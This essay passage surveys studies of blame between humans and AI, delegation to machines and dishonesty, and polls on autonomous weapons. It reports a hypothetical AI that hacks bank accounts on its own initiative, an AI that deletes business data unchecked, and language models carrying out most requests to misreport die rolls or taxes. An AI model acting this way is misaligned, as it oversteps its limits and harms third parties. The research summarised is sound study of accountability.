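People respond more strongly to what the machine does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, invented a case in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. Between 52 and 56 British and American participants read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100:

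| What Brown did | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told it to "generate money quickly"; it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Mentioned that he needed campaign funds; it chose both goal and method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed Brown 37 points less when he left the method open. Some of that drop is reasonable, because ordering a theft is worse than failing to rule one out, and the first version also described him as "a malicious user". The result in the third row is harder to defend, because participants blamed Brown as much as if he had given the vague order, even though he had asked for nothing.

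In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but participants judged Brown less harshly. Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts by itself. But Matthias and Sparrow asked whether anyone could *fairly* bear the blame, and people's readiness to blame someone doesn't show that the blame is fair.

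Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a flawed legal recommendation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.4 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could reject, and 3.9 when the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the recommendation. The AI's rating rose across the same three scenarios, from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8.

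These participants blamed the reviewer less as her control shrank, which is roughly the opposite of what Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. However, Liu and Li varied the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene all at once, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. They also asked only about the reviewer and the AI, so participants could not blame the institution that had reduced her job to a formality.

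### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Each juror judged two cases, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One of them blamed an AI most "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again, so those who had blamed the AI had to reassign its share to the other parties.

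Three jurors had started with identical figures for a case about a leaked manuscript, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's share of the blame to the company, the second divided it among the others in proportion to their own shares, and the third gave it to the victim. If the loss were $100,000 and the court simply deducted the victim's share, the third juror's split would leave the victim with $75,000 instead of $90,000.

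Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 sets of answers. In 71 of these (73%), they gave the victim or the user some of the blame that could have gone to the company. On a stricter measure, which treats proportional increases like the second juror's as neutral, this happened in 26 of 95 (27%). Some of these changes may be second thoughts, which can't be ruled out because no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Also, in two of the four cases, the company did nothing to cause the harm, which gave jurors a reason to blame someone else.

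Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). But in Epstein's first study, people who saw the AI artist as more human-like gave it clearly more responsibility. The results may differ because Epstein and colleagues asked about the AI in the story rather than the AI people use every day.

### What people ask machines to do for them

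The participants in those experiments judged other people. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues' *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), they gave the instructions themselves and could profit from a machine's dishonesty. Each participant saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so a false six paid better than a true one. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports through one of three interfaces. A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results:

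| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train it | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

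Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so the last figure includes people who moved it slightly. But the main findings held when the researchers measured how much the reports differed from the rolls. The stakes were tiny, since the rolls added up to 35 cents and the most anyone could claim was 60 cents.

To cheat by rules, a participant has to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, she can get the same money without specifying any lies. The machine chooses which rolls to misreport, so she has less control over what it does, and she can tell herself that she only asked for profit. A vague instruction weakens both parts of meaningful control because it leaves out the limits she would otherwise have had to state and defend. The machine can't track an objection to lying that she never expressed, and tracing leads back to someone who avoided finding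 out what the machine would do.

Köbis and colleagues think that vagueness makes cheating feel less wrong. They asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the experiment shows what people did but not how responsible they felt. *Rethinking personhood and agency* partly addresses that question by drawing on psychological research. People feel less responsible for an outcome when they see it as another agent's intentional act, and they may excuse a harm by saying that "the system decided".

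Outsiders also seem to accept the excuse, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Brown much less for his vague order. A manager who tells an agent to raise sales "by whatever works" may therefore feel less responsible and be blamed less than one who spells out a dishonest method. Requiring managers to write down what the agent must not do, as Baum and colleagues propose with their normative agenda, would reduce that advantage.

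Vagueness doesn't fully explain the drop in honesty. Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to spell out every rule, which the researchers hadn't expected. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they reported that only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. In the die task, people asked a human agent to cheat about as often as they asked a machine.

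The agents differed more in how they responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 60% in an income tax reporting task and 95% in the die task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, so current rates may differ. A person who refuses a dishonest order is a check on the person who gives it, and delegating to software can remove that check without anyone deciding to. The best substitute the researchers found was a sentence at the end of the user's message that explicitly forbade the particular lie, which requires someone to anticipate it.

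Delegation can also improve behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered US voters from 8 to 12 March, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still in the news. More voters supported than opposed letting AI companies set limits on military use, but the supporters were not a majority. Asked about the dispute, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

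In an earlier poll, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline (ITIF, 2026). Asked to choose between two positions, 53% said companies may limit what customers do with their technology, for example by ruling out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and 29% said companies must give the military full access "to ensure national security".

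Among Republicans, 65% supported limits on use "even if the government wants to use them differently", but only 43% did when the question set those limits against national security. The question also combined surveillance with weapons, so a respondent who worried only about surveillance would have counted as a supporter of limits on both. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published another poll during the dispute and reported overwhelming support for "mandatory human oversight of autonomous weapons".

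### Support for autonomous weapons depends on the scenario

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, asked Americans about developing AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% were opposed and 39% in favour, but that opinions changed when people were asked to suppose that another country was working on such weapons.

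Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the West Point experiment, found the same pattern in survey experiments published in 2016. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. He concluded that earlier polls had measured opposition "in a vacuum".

The largest polls don't vary the scenario. Ipsos conducted them for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reports an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing these weapons and described them as "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". On average, 61% opposed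 their use, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that 66% gave as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% were concerned about technical failures.

Opposition had also been 61% in 2018, up from 56% in 2017, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2018 survey added countries and, as Human Rights Watch (2019) notes, slightly revised the question. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) found the most support in India, at 50%, and the most opposition in Turkey, at 78%. Turkey's government nevertheless insisted in September 2026 that the CCW text created no new legal standards. Human Rights Watch also reported a separate 2019 poll in ten European countries, in which almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for a ban treaty.

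Campaigners also use such polls in a legal argument. Where no treaty covers a weapon, the Martens clause of humanitarian law still protects people under "the dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite majority opposition as evidence of what that conscience requires. Similar results across several years and dozens of countries are some evidence of what people expect by default. But the campaign's question doesn't mention that an enemy might have the same weapons or that using them might save soldiers, and those are the circumstances in which a government would defend their use.

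The polls are even less useful for deciding what human control should consist of, and no poll can establish whether a form of oversight prevents mistakes. The Ipsos question concerns weapons with no human intervention, so opposition to them doesn't show whether people would accept a supervised missile defence, or an officer who approves each target after 20 seconds. Both arrangements could count as "mandatory human oversight". The respondents were also members of the public, and the West Point results suggest that trained officers may judge a machine's advice differently.
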